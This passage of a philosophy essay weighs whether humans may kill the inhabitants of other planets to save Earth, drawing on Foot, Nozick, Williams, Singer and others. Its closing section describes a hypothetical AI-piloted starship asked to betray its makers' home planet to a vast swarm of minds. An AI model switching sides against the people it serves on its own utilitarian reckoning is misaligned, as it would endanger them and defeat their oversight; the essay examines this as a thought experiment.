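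Enough planets can make up for a small probability in the same way. Suppose everyone has an equally good life ahead, and a person is 99% sure that the non-humans don't count at all. By that person's own reckoning, the inhabitants of 101 planets outweigh Earth's. At 99.9%, it would take 1,001 planets.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Sebo finds it plausible that it is often permissible to ignore the chance that the microbes in his body matter, though Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his reasons unclear. But if the cutoff were, say, one in a thousand, a tiny change in the evidence could decide the fate of any number of planets.

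Partial aggregation might help with worms, whose claims would be tiny even if they were sentient. Its implications are less clear for a being with a 1% chance of having full standing. The being's claim is as strong as a human's if we judge it by what the being would lose, but it may be too weak to count at all if we first multiply it by 1%.

Precautionary rules put extra weight on avoiding the worst outcomes. The review essay's example is accepting a certain loss of 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is 5. But caution doesn't by itself determine which mistake to avoid. A person could be cautious about killing beings who might be our equals, or about letting humans die for beings who might count for nothing. With ten planets and equal lives, a rule that avoids the worst possible result would forbid the killing, because 80 billion deaths of beings with full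 standing would be worse than 8 billion. It would still forbid the killing if the chance that the non-humans counted were one in a billion.

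## Does it matter that saving humans requires killing?

The inhabitants of ten planets would lose the same things whether a disaster or humans killed them, so total utilitarians regard the two events as equally bad. Most people think killing needs far more justification than failing to save, and some think it also matters how the deaths help save others and whether the victims are attacking anyone. These beliefs give reasons to judge four versions of the planets case differently.

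- Rescue: a disaster threatens both Earth and the planets, and a rescuer can save only one side.
- Diversion: a burst of radiation is heading for Earth, and someone can deflect it, but only towards the planets.
- Use: humans will die of a disease without a serum, which they can make only from the bodies of the planets' inhabitants.
- Attack: the inhabitants are on their way to destroy Earth, and only killing them all will stop them.

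The versions differ, but in each one either 8 billion humans or N × 8 billion non-humans die, so the utilitarian condition for saving the humans is always h > N × s.

| Version | Does saving Earth injure anyone? | Does the plan need the deaths? | Are the victims a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | No | No | No |
| Diversion | Yes, by redirecting a threat | No | No |
| Use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack | Yes | Yes, to stop the attack | Some of them |

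### Injuring people and failing to help them

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compared two people who can each exchange one life for five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workers, but only onto a track where one man is working. A judge can save five hostages from rioters by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Nearly everyone thinks the driver should steer towards the one man, but most people are appalled by the judge's plan.

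Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties, such as not killing people, from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to help five others, and the duty not to injure is usually stricter. Foot thinks there is something wrong with people who let strangers starve in distant countries, but she considers sending them poisoned food a different matter. Even parents, who have the strictest duty to help, may not commit murder to get food for their starving children.

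In the rescue version, the rescuer can help only one of two groups, and Foot would help the larger one. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a reply printed directly after Foot's essay. She imagines a doctor who gives one patient a whole supply of a drug that could have saved five others. She argues that the doctor has wronged none of the five, because none of them was entitled to the drug and the doctor didn't waste it. She accepts that larger numbers are a good reason to help a group, but denies that a rescuer must act on it. On her view, a human who saved Earth instead of the ten planets would wrong nobody, unless the choice showed "some ignoble contempt" for the planets' inhabitants.

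The use version is much like the judge's case, so Foot's distinction counts against the killing even at h = 100s. She leaves open whether enough good could ever outweigh the duty not to injure.

The diversion version is harder to classify. Foot's driver is already driving the tram, but someone who deflects radiation away from Earth would otherwise have injured nobody. Many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, treat redirecting a threat more leniently than starting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes this leniency as applying when someone redirects a threat from many people to one or a few. If lives count equally, diverting the radiation to ten planets endangers more lives than it protects. A deontologist could allow it at h = 100s only by measuring the threat in welfare rather than lives.

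Consequentialists object that the distinction between doing and allowing has no moral weight in itself. For example, someone who sees a baby face down in a puddle and walks past seems as blameworthy as someone who drowns it. Other critics argue that failing to act is just another way of causing something. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that the distinction also doesn't matter in the right way to the people who are left to die because of it. The humans on Earth would lose no less if someone allowed their deaths than if someone caused them.

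The baby case shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing when saving them would be easy, but not that the two are equally bad when the only way to save one person is to kill another. The objection about victims is stronger, but both populations in the planets case are potential victims. Each would prefer whatever policy saves it, so their preferences don't settle what to do unless we have some way to weigh them against each other.

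### Killing as a means or as a side effect

Catholic theologians have long taught a different principle, the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing it as a means to the same good would be wrong.

Foot shows how this separates the driver from the judge. If the man on the track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver wouldn't climb down and kill him with a crowbar. But if hanging the innocent man proved difficult, the judge would have to make sure he died some other way. Similarly, the humans in the diversion version could be glad if the inhabitants evacuated their planets in time, but in the use version they would have to hunt down the evacuees.

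Foot once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but she came to think that her own distinction between injuring and helping handles such cases better. In one example, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would do nothing to save the five, so it would be a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. The doctrine alone doesn't explain why, but Foot's distinction does.

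Some deontologists focus on the victim instead of the killer's intentions. They forbid using a person's body, labour or talents without consent. Suppose humans need the matter of the ten planets to build a shield. The shield would work just as well if the planets were empty, so building it doesn't use anybody. Under these theories, whether other killings are permissible depends on their consequences, so at h = 100s the theories could allow humans to destroy the planets for building material but not to make the serum. I doubt many people would see such a large difference between the two.

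A defender of double effect might reply that blowing up an inhabited planet is too close to killing its inhabitants for their deaths to be a mere side effect. Foot describes explorers with a stick of dynamite who are trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. She thinks it would be ridiculous for them to say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But she admits it is hard to say how close is too close. The planets' inhabitants, unlike the fat man, aren't themselves in the way.

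Consequentialists object that a killer who is certain that people will die is not excused by merely foreseeing their deaths rather than intending them. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with imagined gravediggers who sold the same oil to get more work. Only the gravediggers intended anyone to die, but all of them were murderers. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect can agree, since they claim only that intention sometimes makes a difference, when the good at stake is large enough.

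A newer objection to a ban on killing one person to save two comes from a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, which *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026) summarises. Three people are in suitcases, one on a bridge and two on the railway track below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train and save the two on the track. If each person is equally likely to be in each place, pushing raises everyone's chance of survival from one third to two thirds. The ban then forbids something all three have reason to want.

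The same reasoning opposes killing the populations of ten planets to save one when lives count equally. If nobody knew which of the eleven planets was Earth, each being would have a 1 in 11 chance of surviving if the killing went ahead and a 10 in 11 chance if it didn't. At h = 100s the reasoning might favour the killing, but only if the beings didn't know which species they belonged to, which is much harder to imagine than not knowing what is outside a suitcase.

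### What if the inhabitants are attacking?

Most people think that someone may kill a murderer in self-defence, or even several murderers at once. A murderer is a culpable threat, whereas an innocent threat endangers others without being at fault. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick gives the example of a man who has been thrown down a well and will crush the person at the bottom unless that person disintegrates him with a ray gun. Nozick thinks that the usual ban on violence against innocent people doesn't settle such cases, and that different principles must apply to innocent threats.

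Foot agrees that it may matter whether a person's presence is the threat, but she is stricter about at least one case. If a child's presence were certain to cause its mother's death, Foot thinks nobody would be justified in killing the child to save her. Philosophers who agreed about killing culpable attackers might still disagree about killing the planets' inhabitants if a third civilisation had tricked them into attacking Earth.

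Killing a whole population also means killing bystanders. Suppose that 1% of the inhabitants of ten planets are culpable attackers. Killing everyone would kill 800 million attackers and 79.2 billion bystanders, including children and opponents of the war. Even if the attackers' deaths counted for nothing, almost ten bystanders would die for every human saved. The bystanders killed would be fewer than the humans saved only if more than 90% of the inhabitants were attackers.

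For total utilitarians, culpability doesn't reduce the value of anybody's welfare. Suppose all lives have equal value, and all the inhabitants of two planets, each as populous as Earth, attack Earth. The humans should apparently let themselves die, since defending themselves would kill twice as many. A utilitarian can reply that resistance deters other attackers. But that makes the right to self-defence depend on whether anyone is left to deter, which seems to me a serious problem.

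### Why not kill to prevent more killing?

Nozick's side constraints apply even when violating one would prevent more violations by others. Rawling's *Deontology* gives the obvious consequentialist reply that if intentionally killing innocent people is bad, there should be as little of it as possible. In Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), five people are each about to murder a different victim, and a protagonist can prevent all five murders by killing a sixth person. Similarly, five aggressors might each be about to exterminate the population of a different planet, one of them Earth, and one person could stop them by exterminating the population of a sixth.

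The usual defence is that the constraint gives each agent a personal duty not to commit murder, rather than a duty to minimise the number of murders in the universe. Critics find this self-absorbed, since it lets people stay innocent while the world gets much worse. Another defence is that wrongs to different victims can't be added up. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that harms presumably can't be added up then either, which would leave the tram driver no reason to prefer killing one worker to killing five.

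The constraint also has strange implications for what people should hope for. Compare three outcomes:

1. The protagonist does nothing, and five people die.
2. The protagonist kills the sixth person, and the five survive.
3. The protagonist kills the sixth person, but the five die anyway.

Anyone who wants the protagonist to respect the constraint seems to prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2. Outcome 2 is better than outcome 3 by five lives, so outcome 1 should be better than outcome 3 by more than five lives, although they differ only by one extra killing. A deontologist can avoid this by saying that constraints are about what the protagonist may do and that bystanders may hope for outcome 2, though it is a little odd to hope that someone will do something they must not.

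Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that two acts can each be wrong even though doing both is permissible. For example, suppose one machine takes ten years of life from every human and gives twelve to every inhabitant of another planet, while a second machine does the reverse. Running either machine alone harms one population for the other's benefit, but running both gives everyone two extra years. Huemer thinks consequentialism solves the puzzle most naturally.

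Constraints have one practical advantage. Foot describes a tyrant who will torture five people unless someone else tortures one. If everyone had to minimise torture, anyone wicked enough could make decent people do terrible things by threatening to do something worse.

### Constraints with a breaking point

Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Few people would go that far. Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints may be broken to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". In the passage on animals, he adds that one may feel a constraint isn't absolute if breaking it would save people from excruciating suffering. So even Nozick doesn't claim that the constraint against killing the planets' inhabitants is absolute.

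Threshold deontologists answer the question that he avoided. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once the number is large enough. The case for the act is stronger if it averts something horrible than if it only makes people better off. This matters in the reverse case, because a threshold that allows killing humans to save other beings needn't allow killing them to make those beings happier.

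A simple version uses a ratio, T, which is the number of lives that a killer must save for each life taken. If a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, T must be more than 5. Suppose that T is 1,000 and that all lives count equally.

| Killed to save 8 billion humans | Lives saved per life taken | Permissible at T = 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | Yes |
| 8 million | 1,000 | Just |
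| 8 billion (one planet) | 1 | No |
| 80 billion (ten planets) | 0.1 | No |

In general, the ratio for the planets case is

8 billion ÷ (N × 8 billion) = 1/N

The ratio is at most 1 when N is at least 1, so any threshold above 1 forbids the killing. In the reverse case the ratio is N, so killing all humans could be permissible if it saved a thousand planets.

If the threshold measures welfare instead of lives, killing the non-humans is permissible only if h ≥ T × N × s. Total utilitarianism is roughly the special case where T = 1. With ten planets and T = 1,000, each human would need to have at least 10,000 times as much to lose as each non-human. Someone who accepts the equal wrongness thesis can reject a welfare threshold altogether, because that thesis ignores how much each victim loses.

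Another version gives much weaker protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fixed threshold, at which consequences determine what is right once they become awful enough, however serious the wrong needed to prevent them. The deaths of 8 billion humans would surely be awful enough. With equal lives, the killing would still be unjustified, because it would save no more lives than it takes. But at h = 100s and with ten planets, the constraint would lapse and the ordinary utilitarian sum would favour killing 80 billion beings. A fixed threshold is a poor guide when there are billions of lives on both sides, though it works well for one hostage and a bomb.

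### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Alexander asks why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore himself sums up the complaint that thresholds look like alien additions that deontologists make only to escape counterexamples.

Alexander also describes a perverse way to reach the threshold. Suppose T = 1,000, and 999 people will die unless someone kills an innocent bystander. Killing the bystander is forbidden, but it becomes permissible if somebody puts one more person in danger, because there are then 1,000 people to save. In the reverse case, someone with 999 planets to save could endanger another one to justify killing humanity. Threshold deontologists could refuse to count victims whom the killer had put in danger. But this would need a further rule, and it wouldn't explain why the thousandth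 victim matters so much when the danger is an accident.

One reply is that little should change at the threshold where killing becomes acceptable. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a similar idea about moral status, on which thresholds mark moderate rather than radical shifts. A killing just below the threshold might then be slightly wrong, and one just above it barely acceptable. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the decision itself a matter of degree. Whether killing humanity would save 999 planets or 1,000, the person deciding must either do it or not.

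Another reply makes the threshold depend on the strength of the constraint, so that worse wrongs require more good to justify them. The ratio T already works this way, because killing twice as many people requires saving twice as many. But this approach resembles consequentialism with different weights, because someone who counts each person they kill as 1,000 deaths, and then minimises the total, will reach the same verdicts.

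Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, argues that saving people by killing differs morally from saving them without killing, even when the killing is right. She compares Claudia, who saves 10,000 people by giving away money she can easily spare, with Janik, who can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by cutting a detonator out of an innocent bystander. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. We would admire Claudia for acting with pride and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik's character if he acted the same way. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse" because he has compromised a person's dignity, even though he acted rightly.

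This is Johnson's answer to Alexander's charge that threshold deontologists treat people as expendable resources once enough is at stake. The constraint still applies to Janik, and he permissibly infringes it. Johnson also argues that respecting people means taking account of those who will die if the agent does nothing, so the threshold comes from respect for persons, not consequentialism. This explains why there could be a threshold, but it doesn't determine the number. It also offers the victims less than it may seem to, since remorse doesn't help them once they are dead.

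### Is extinction worse than all the deaths?

Some people would object that counting lives ignores the most important loss, the end of humanity. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilisation and continue it for a very long time.

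Extinction also ends languages, sciences and projects that no individual owns. This applies to non-humans too, whether the loss is bad in itself or only bad for individuals. Let E be the extra loss when a species and its civilisation end, and suppose E is the same for every species.

| Who lives on the ten planets | Extinctions if humans kill them | Extinctions if the humans die |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate species | 10 | 1 |
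| One species, with no other home | 1 | 1 |
| One species, with survivors elsewhere | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, extinction is a stronger reason to spare the non-humans than to save the humans. In the second row, extinction cancels out. It favours the humans only in the third row, and even then E has to be large. If lives are equal, the loss is 8 billion × s plus E if the humans die, and 80 billion × s if the non-humans are killed, so E would have to be as bad as 72 billion deaths to make up the difference.

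Arguing that human civilisation is worth more than the others replaces the argument about extinction with a judgement about quality. Humanity dying out because nobody acted would be a terrible loss, but killing the others to prevent it would mean exterminating a people. Someone who thinks that extermination is a wrong beyond the individual murders has an extra reason not to do it.

### "Three Worlds Collide"

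Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct, includes two proposals to kill on this scale. Its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces an alien species whose adults eat nearly all of their children, who can talk and who scream as they are eaten. One of the human crew wants to invade, even though many adults would die, because each year the aliens kill ten times as many children as there are adults. Another asks what would happen when the rescued children grew up, and whether humans would then wipe out the species. The commander refuses to fire on aliens who haven't fired first.

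The crew then meets a more powerful species that wants to abolish suffering. It plans to alter the child-eaters by force and to change humans so that they no longer feel pain. In one of the story's two endings, the crew blows up the star of a human colony, killing 15 billion people, to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

The argument for killing is that the future of the whole species is at stake. The colony's president objects that nobody has tested the method, so billions might die for nothing, and demands more time to evacuate. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths count as a side effect, since the plan would work even better if the colony were empty. But the crew creates the explosion instead of redirecting one, which makes the plan more like Foot's gas case. The deaths also don't prevent other deaths. The commander expects altered humans to keep art, stories and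 love, and thinks they would be "less than human", but not by much. At T = 1,000, the crew would need to save 15 trillion people from something as bad as death to justify the killing.

The story is more persuasive about psychology than about ethics. As the colony's star explodes, one character says that killing billions is easy for people who only have to press a button and are sure they are right, even if they are wrong.

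### Can utilitarians rule the killing out?

A utilitarian can give several practical reasons to distrust any calculation that favours extermination. The killing is certain, for instance, while the rescue usually isn't. Foot notes that rescuers found Dudley and Stephens not long after the two sailors had killed the cabin boy. Suppose that humans have a probability q of surviving if they kill the inhabitants, and r if they don't. Killing maximises expected welfare only if

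(q − r) × h > N × s

Suppose there are ten planets and h = 20s. If the humans will survive with the killing and die without it, the killing gains 20s, twice the 10s it destroys. But if their chance of survival is 80% with the killing (q) and 40% without it (r), the expected gain is only 8s, which is less than the 10s destroyed, so the humans should not kill.

The people estimating these numbers would also have a very strong motive to overestimate the human advantage. At h = 100s and with ten planets, overestimating it by a factor of ten is enough to wrongly favour killing, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Killing would also set a precedent. A civilisation that exterminates others whenever its own welfare seems greater gives its neighbours a reason to strike first and any happier species an argument for exterminating it.

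These are good reasons for a firm rule against such killings, and in practice they may be decisive. But they depend on facts that we can assume away in the planets case. If the numbers are right, the rescue is certain, and nobody will ever find out, then a total utilitarian has to accept the killing at h = 100s with ten planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this difficulty as a challenge to anyone who justifies rules by their results, since they must explain why we should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

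The practical reasons also don't explain why the inhabitants themselves would have a complaint, only why humans would probably be making a mistake by killing them. If killing them really would have produced more total welfare, a utilitarian who spared them out of caution would have acted sensibly but, by utilitarian standards, wrongly.

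## May humans favour humans because they are human?

Someone could accept that the inhabitants of ten planets have the same moral standing as humans and just as much to lose, and still want to kill them to save Earth, only because the people on Earth are human. This is an appeal to loyalty, like a parent's loyalty to their child.

Critics call this preference for humans speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists, including Kagan and Bernard Williams, have explicitly defended it. Williams ends *The Human Prejudice* by imagining that aliens arrive on Earth, so his defence bears directly on the planets case.

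### Important to whom?

Williams starts by denying that humans have any importance to the universe, high or low. He thinks human activities can matter only from somebody's point of view. Renaissance writers celebrated humans as the most perfect creatures, while Martin Luther thought they were wretched and fallen, but both assumed that the human condition mattered in the scheme of things. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made a similar assumption when he dwelt on how tiny the Earth is, as if its size counted against humans.

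People can therefore favour humans because humans are more important *to us*, without believing that they are more important in some absolute sense. This makes the preference easier to defend but limits what it can justify. A human who kills the planets' inhabitants for this reason can't also claim that the universe would have been worse off without humanity, or expect a visitor from a third civilisation to agree.

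A critic might reply that a preference with no further reason behind it is a prejudice, and that "they're human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams points out that racists have rarely relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or moral weakness, which were false but at least looked relevant. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such further claim. If people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking what those inside are like.

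Williams also doubts that anyone could find a deeper reason to favour humans. Humans have literature and technology, but insects have diversified just as amazingly. Anyone who says it is simply better for culture to flourish is either appealing to cosmic importance again or repeating the human preference. He also asks why self-awareness and rationality should count. If they count because we value them, being human can count for the same reason.

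The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that the contrast with racism is an accident of history. Racists could have cited race alone, and people who favour humans could have offered bad rationalisations, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it might have been otherwise. Grau is probably right about what Williams meant. But a racist who stopped making false claims about intelligence and cited race alone would be no more justified than before, so the contrast does little to show that favouring humans is acceptable. Williams admits that the preference could still be a prejudice, despite the contrast.

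Williams has another reason for thinking that racism differs from favouring humans over other animals. A white man who thinks the only question about other races is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. Other animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question is how we should treat them. This distinguishes racism from favouring humans over cows, but not from favouring humans over other sapient beings. Williams says that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would be seriously underestimating the problem. The planets' inhabitants could argue back, so this part of his defence can't be used against them.

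### An observer who takes on all suffering

Utilitarians often correct for bias by imagining an impartial observer who knows everything and cares equally about every creature. In the simplest version, the observer wants as little suffering as possible. Williams asks what it would be like to take on, even for a few seconds, all creatures' suffering at one moment. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could, along with any other planets with similar suffering.

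A person who cared equally about all suffering wouldn't have to choose between Earth and the ten planets, because they would want to destroy all eleven. Williams concludes that our inability to care in this way is necessary for our sanity and isn't a bias that needs correcting.

Singer replied in 2009 that this observer would suit only a negative utilitarian, who wants to minimise suffering and gives no weight to happiness. Singer has never held that view. He also counts pleasures and satisfactions, and thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who did the same to want to destroy the planet. Savulescu made the same objection.

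Grau thinks both of them missed Williams's point. He argues that Williams knew what Singer believed and chose the simplest version because the problem affects every version. An observer who really felt the world's suffering would be so tormented that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this with *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if it means torturing one small child to death. He concedes that refusing to create a world differs from destroying one that exists.

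Even if Grau is right about how the observer would feel, utilitarians can compare outcomes without feeling everything. A hospital manager can see that 80 deaths are worse than eight without experiencing any of them. The argument also doesn't support favouring humans in particular. If it succeeded, it would show that people can't act on sympathy for everyone at once, but it wouldn't show whose suffering they may leave out. Williams needs another reason to favour humans, and he tries to find one by imagining an encounter with aliens.

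### Which side are you on?

In the version that Williams finds difficult, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to instability. They therefore plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

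Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would organise under a slogan like "Defend humanity". He compares them to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. In his view, people already use the idea of species loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely state it because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal for its own kind.

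The collaborators might answer that correct moral principles are ones that any rational being could share, including the aliens. Williams replies that such principles wouldn't necessarily tell two very different species how to live together. The two species might be able to do no better than sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance, which would let humans keep their peculiarities. But if they have to live together, shared principles might not protect those peculiarities.

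Williams then considers a harder case, in which the aliens are fair-minded, know human history well, and conclude that humans are beyond reform and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until somebody removes them. He thinks people who rely only on universal principles might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

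In his 2009 reply, which Grau quotes, Singer says it is far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks the right and courageous response would be to reject the instinct to back one's own tribe or species, and to join whichever side was doing right.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the question again when he interviewed Singer in *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen imagined aliens who might do away with humans and be happier on Earth than humans are, and said he knew no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. Singer first assumed that the aliens were wise and gave full weight to human interests. Cowen then dropped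 that assumption and supposed only that they were happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still wouldn't side with the humans, because what was good for the aliens would then happen to be what produced the most happiness overall. He said that people may support a football team without thinking it deserves to win, but that they shouldn't choose a side this way when everything is at stake.

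Singer's answer depends on how much welfare the aliens would gain by taking over Earth, not only on how happy they are. Suppose that 8 billion aliens have 90 units of welfare each where they live now and would have 100 each on Earth, while 8 billion humans would lose 50 each by dying. The aliens are happier than the humans, but they would gain only 10 units each, so a utilitarian should fight for the humans. The aliens would have the better case only if they had nowhere else to live or if there were many more of them.

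Cowen also asked what Singer would do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness. Singer said he would still try to use overall happiness, but that if this proved impossible he wouldn't know what to do. In the planets case, nobody has a reliable way to compare the welfare of humans with that of an unknown species, so a utilitarian who has given up species loyalty may have no basis for choosing between them.

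William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leader of the effective altruism movement, took a position between Williams's and Singer's in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). He sees no particular reason to expect a civilisation that began with humans to be better than one that began with aliens. Cowen said he would still bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans. MacAskill answered that he isn't certain impartiality is correct, so he gives some credence to a view on which humans count for more. He therefore gives humans some extra weight, but thinks favouring them by 10,000 to 1 would be a mistake. For example, he would reject a gamble with a 50% chance of saving humanity and a 50% chance of wiping out both humans and aliens.

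### Who has a reason to be loyal?

Williams held that a person has a reason to do anything, including favouring humans, only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. Savulescu objected that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that this objection makes the theory sound cruder than it is, since deliberation and imagination can bring people to care about new things. A person's motivations also include loyalties and long-term projects, not just current desires.

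Even with these additions, the theory doesn't imply that every human has a reason to side with humanity. If Singer has thought the matter through and still feels no special loyalty to his species, Williams can't say that Singer is overlooking a reason, only that most people aren't like him. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, in part by trying to explain why Williams's position seems so misguided to people who favour genetic enhancement.

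Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the people on Earth are made of silicon instead of carbon. Hardly anyone would care, he argues, so species isn't what people value. Grau answers that people care about human beings as a kind they recognised long before anyone knew about genes. The silicon people would still belong to that kind, and the discovery would show only that the biological definition isn't the important one.

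This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes species loyalty a weaker reason to kill the planets' inhabitants. If the silicon people count as human, it is presumably because they look like other humans and share a life with them. Sapient aliens who had lived alongside humans for centuries might come to count as "one of us" in the same way. Human loyalty would then exclude the planets' inhabitants mainly because humans hadn't met them yet. Grau's view is compatible with this, because he argues only that being human can matter morally, without saying how much, and he allows that a non-human could have equal or even higher standing.

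### What if the others are loyal too?

If humans may favour humans because they are human, the planets' inhabitants may presumably favour their own kind for the same reason. Let p be how many times as much someone counts a unit of welfare for their own species as for another. A loyal human then thinks that killing the non-humans is better if

p × h > N × s

This looks like the earlier formula with the standing multiplier m, but m is supposed to be the same whoever is deciding, whereas p applies to the decider's own species. The next table assumes that p is 20, all lives are equal and all the non-humans belong to one species. In each row, everyone on one planet will die unless somebody kills everyone on ten others. The numbers in brackets compare the weighted loss of the one planet with that of the other ten.

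| Doomed planet | Ten other planets | A loyal human | A loyal non-human | A neutral visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Non-human | Kill (20 to 10) | Don't kill (1 to 200) | Don't kill (1 to 10) |
| Non-human | Human | Don't kill (1 to 200) | Kill (20 to 10) | Don't kill (1 to 10) |

Anyone who accepts the human's reasoning in the first row must also accept the non-human's reasoning in the second, which leads to the killing of 80 billion humans. The humans could fight back, but they couldn't fault the non-humans' reasoning.

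It is consistent to hold that humans may favour humans and aliens may favour aliens. Two parents on a beach can each be right to swim towards their own drowning child, although each would prefer the other to help. Williams could accept this, since he never claimed that his reasons would persuade anyone outside the species. The view becomes inconsistent only if a human insists that human loyalty counts and alien loyalty doesn't. To justify that, the person would need some fact that makes humans special from every point of view, and Williams has argued that there is no such fact.

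The symmetry is still a problem. People can usually use morality to settle conflicts, or at least to say who is in the wrong. But if loyalty alone could justify killing, both sides in a war of extermination would be in the right, and peaceful neighbours would have a reason to strike first. A pact against such killings would remove this danger, and two equally loyal species could both have reason to sign it.

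### Saving one's own and killing for them

The parents on the beach are only choosing whom to help. Most people think a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers, and perhaps instead of five. But hardly anyone thinks the parent may kill a stranger for an organ the child needs. This suggests that loyalty affects whom people may choose to help, but doesn't weaken the constraint against killing.

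Williams's examples fit this pattern. People rush to save humans from a burning building, defend themselves when aliens attack and refuse to let benevolent managers remake their culture. None of these people kills anyone who has left them alone. His comparison with the Basques also suggests a limit. Many people sympathise with a small nation that wants to preserve its identity, but they wouldn't let it exterminate ten other nations, even to survive. Williams also warns about the lies and "sheer violence" that often accompany group loyalty.

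Loyalty is therefore most persuasive in the rescue version of the planets case, where a disaster threatens everyone and a human can reach only one side. If p is 20, a loyal human may save Earth and leave ten planets of equally good lives to die. If the inhabitants are attacking, self-defence already provides most of the justification for killing them, so loyalty adds little. If they are innocent and only killing them will save Earth, the parent's case counts against the killing.

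A defender of loyalty could answer that it does weigh against the constraint, but only when the stakes are very high. Suppose that killers may count their own species' welfare p times over. With the earlier welfare threshold of T = 1,000, ten planets and equal lives, killing the inhabitants to save Earth would then require

p ≥ 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

This is the ratio MacAskill thought would be a mistake. A person who used it in rescues would have to save one human rather than 9,999 aliens with equally good lives ahead of them, which goes far beyond ordinary loyalty.

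The defender might also say that the survival of a whole people is a special case, unlike the survival of one child. But the planets' inhabitants are also a whole people, or several, and they would be killed so that another people could survive.

### A swarm that wants the Earth

A case from an online debate about AI tests species loyalty against much larger numbers. An AI-piloted starship built by humans finds a swarm of computers around a star, running about 10^33 simulated minds, all sapient and very fast. The minds want to colonise another star system, and they ask the ship for the location of its makers' home planet, where about 10^10 people live. They would strip-mine the planet and make its inhabitants extinct, as they did to the previous inhabitants of their own system. They argue that the ship should help because they outnumber the people by 10^23 to one and would outweigh them even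 if each mind counted for very little.

The commenter who proposed the case wants the ship to refuse and then destroy itself or, better, to destroy itself without answering. He thinks any AI that would change sides because of the numbers is dangerous to build.

The swarm's size doesn't quite prove its case, because its members aren't dying and the comparison depends on how much each would gain from the conquest. If each human would lose 40 good years, the swarm's total gain is larger only if each mind gains more than a human does from about a hundred-trillionth of a second of good life. That is a tiny amount, but the existing minds might gain nothing from a distant colony, and most of the benefit would go to new copies who don't exist yet. Total utilitarians would count those copies, and would probably have to side with the swarm unless they could find it another planet. Partial aggregation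 would protect the humans from the existing minds' claims, which are far too weak to compete with a human life.

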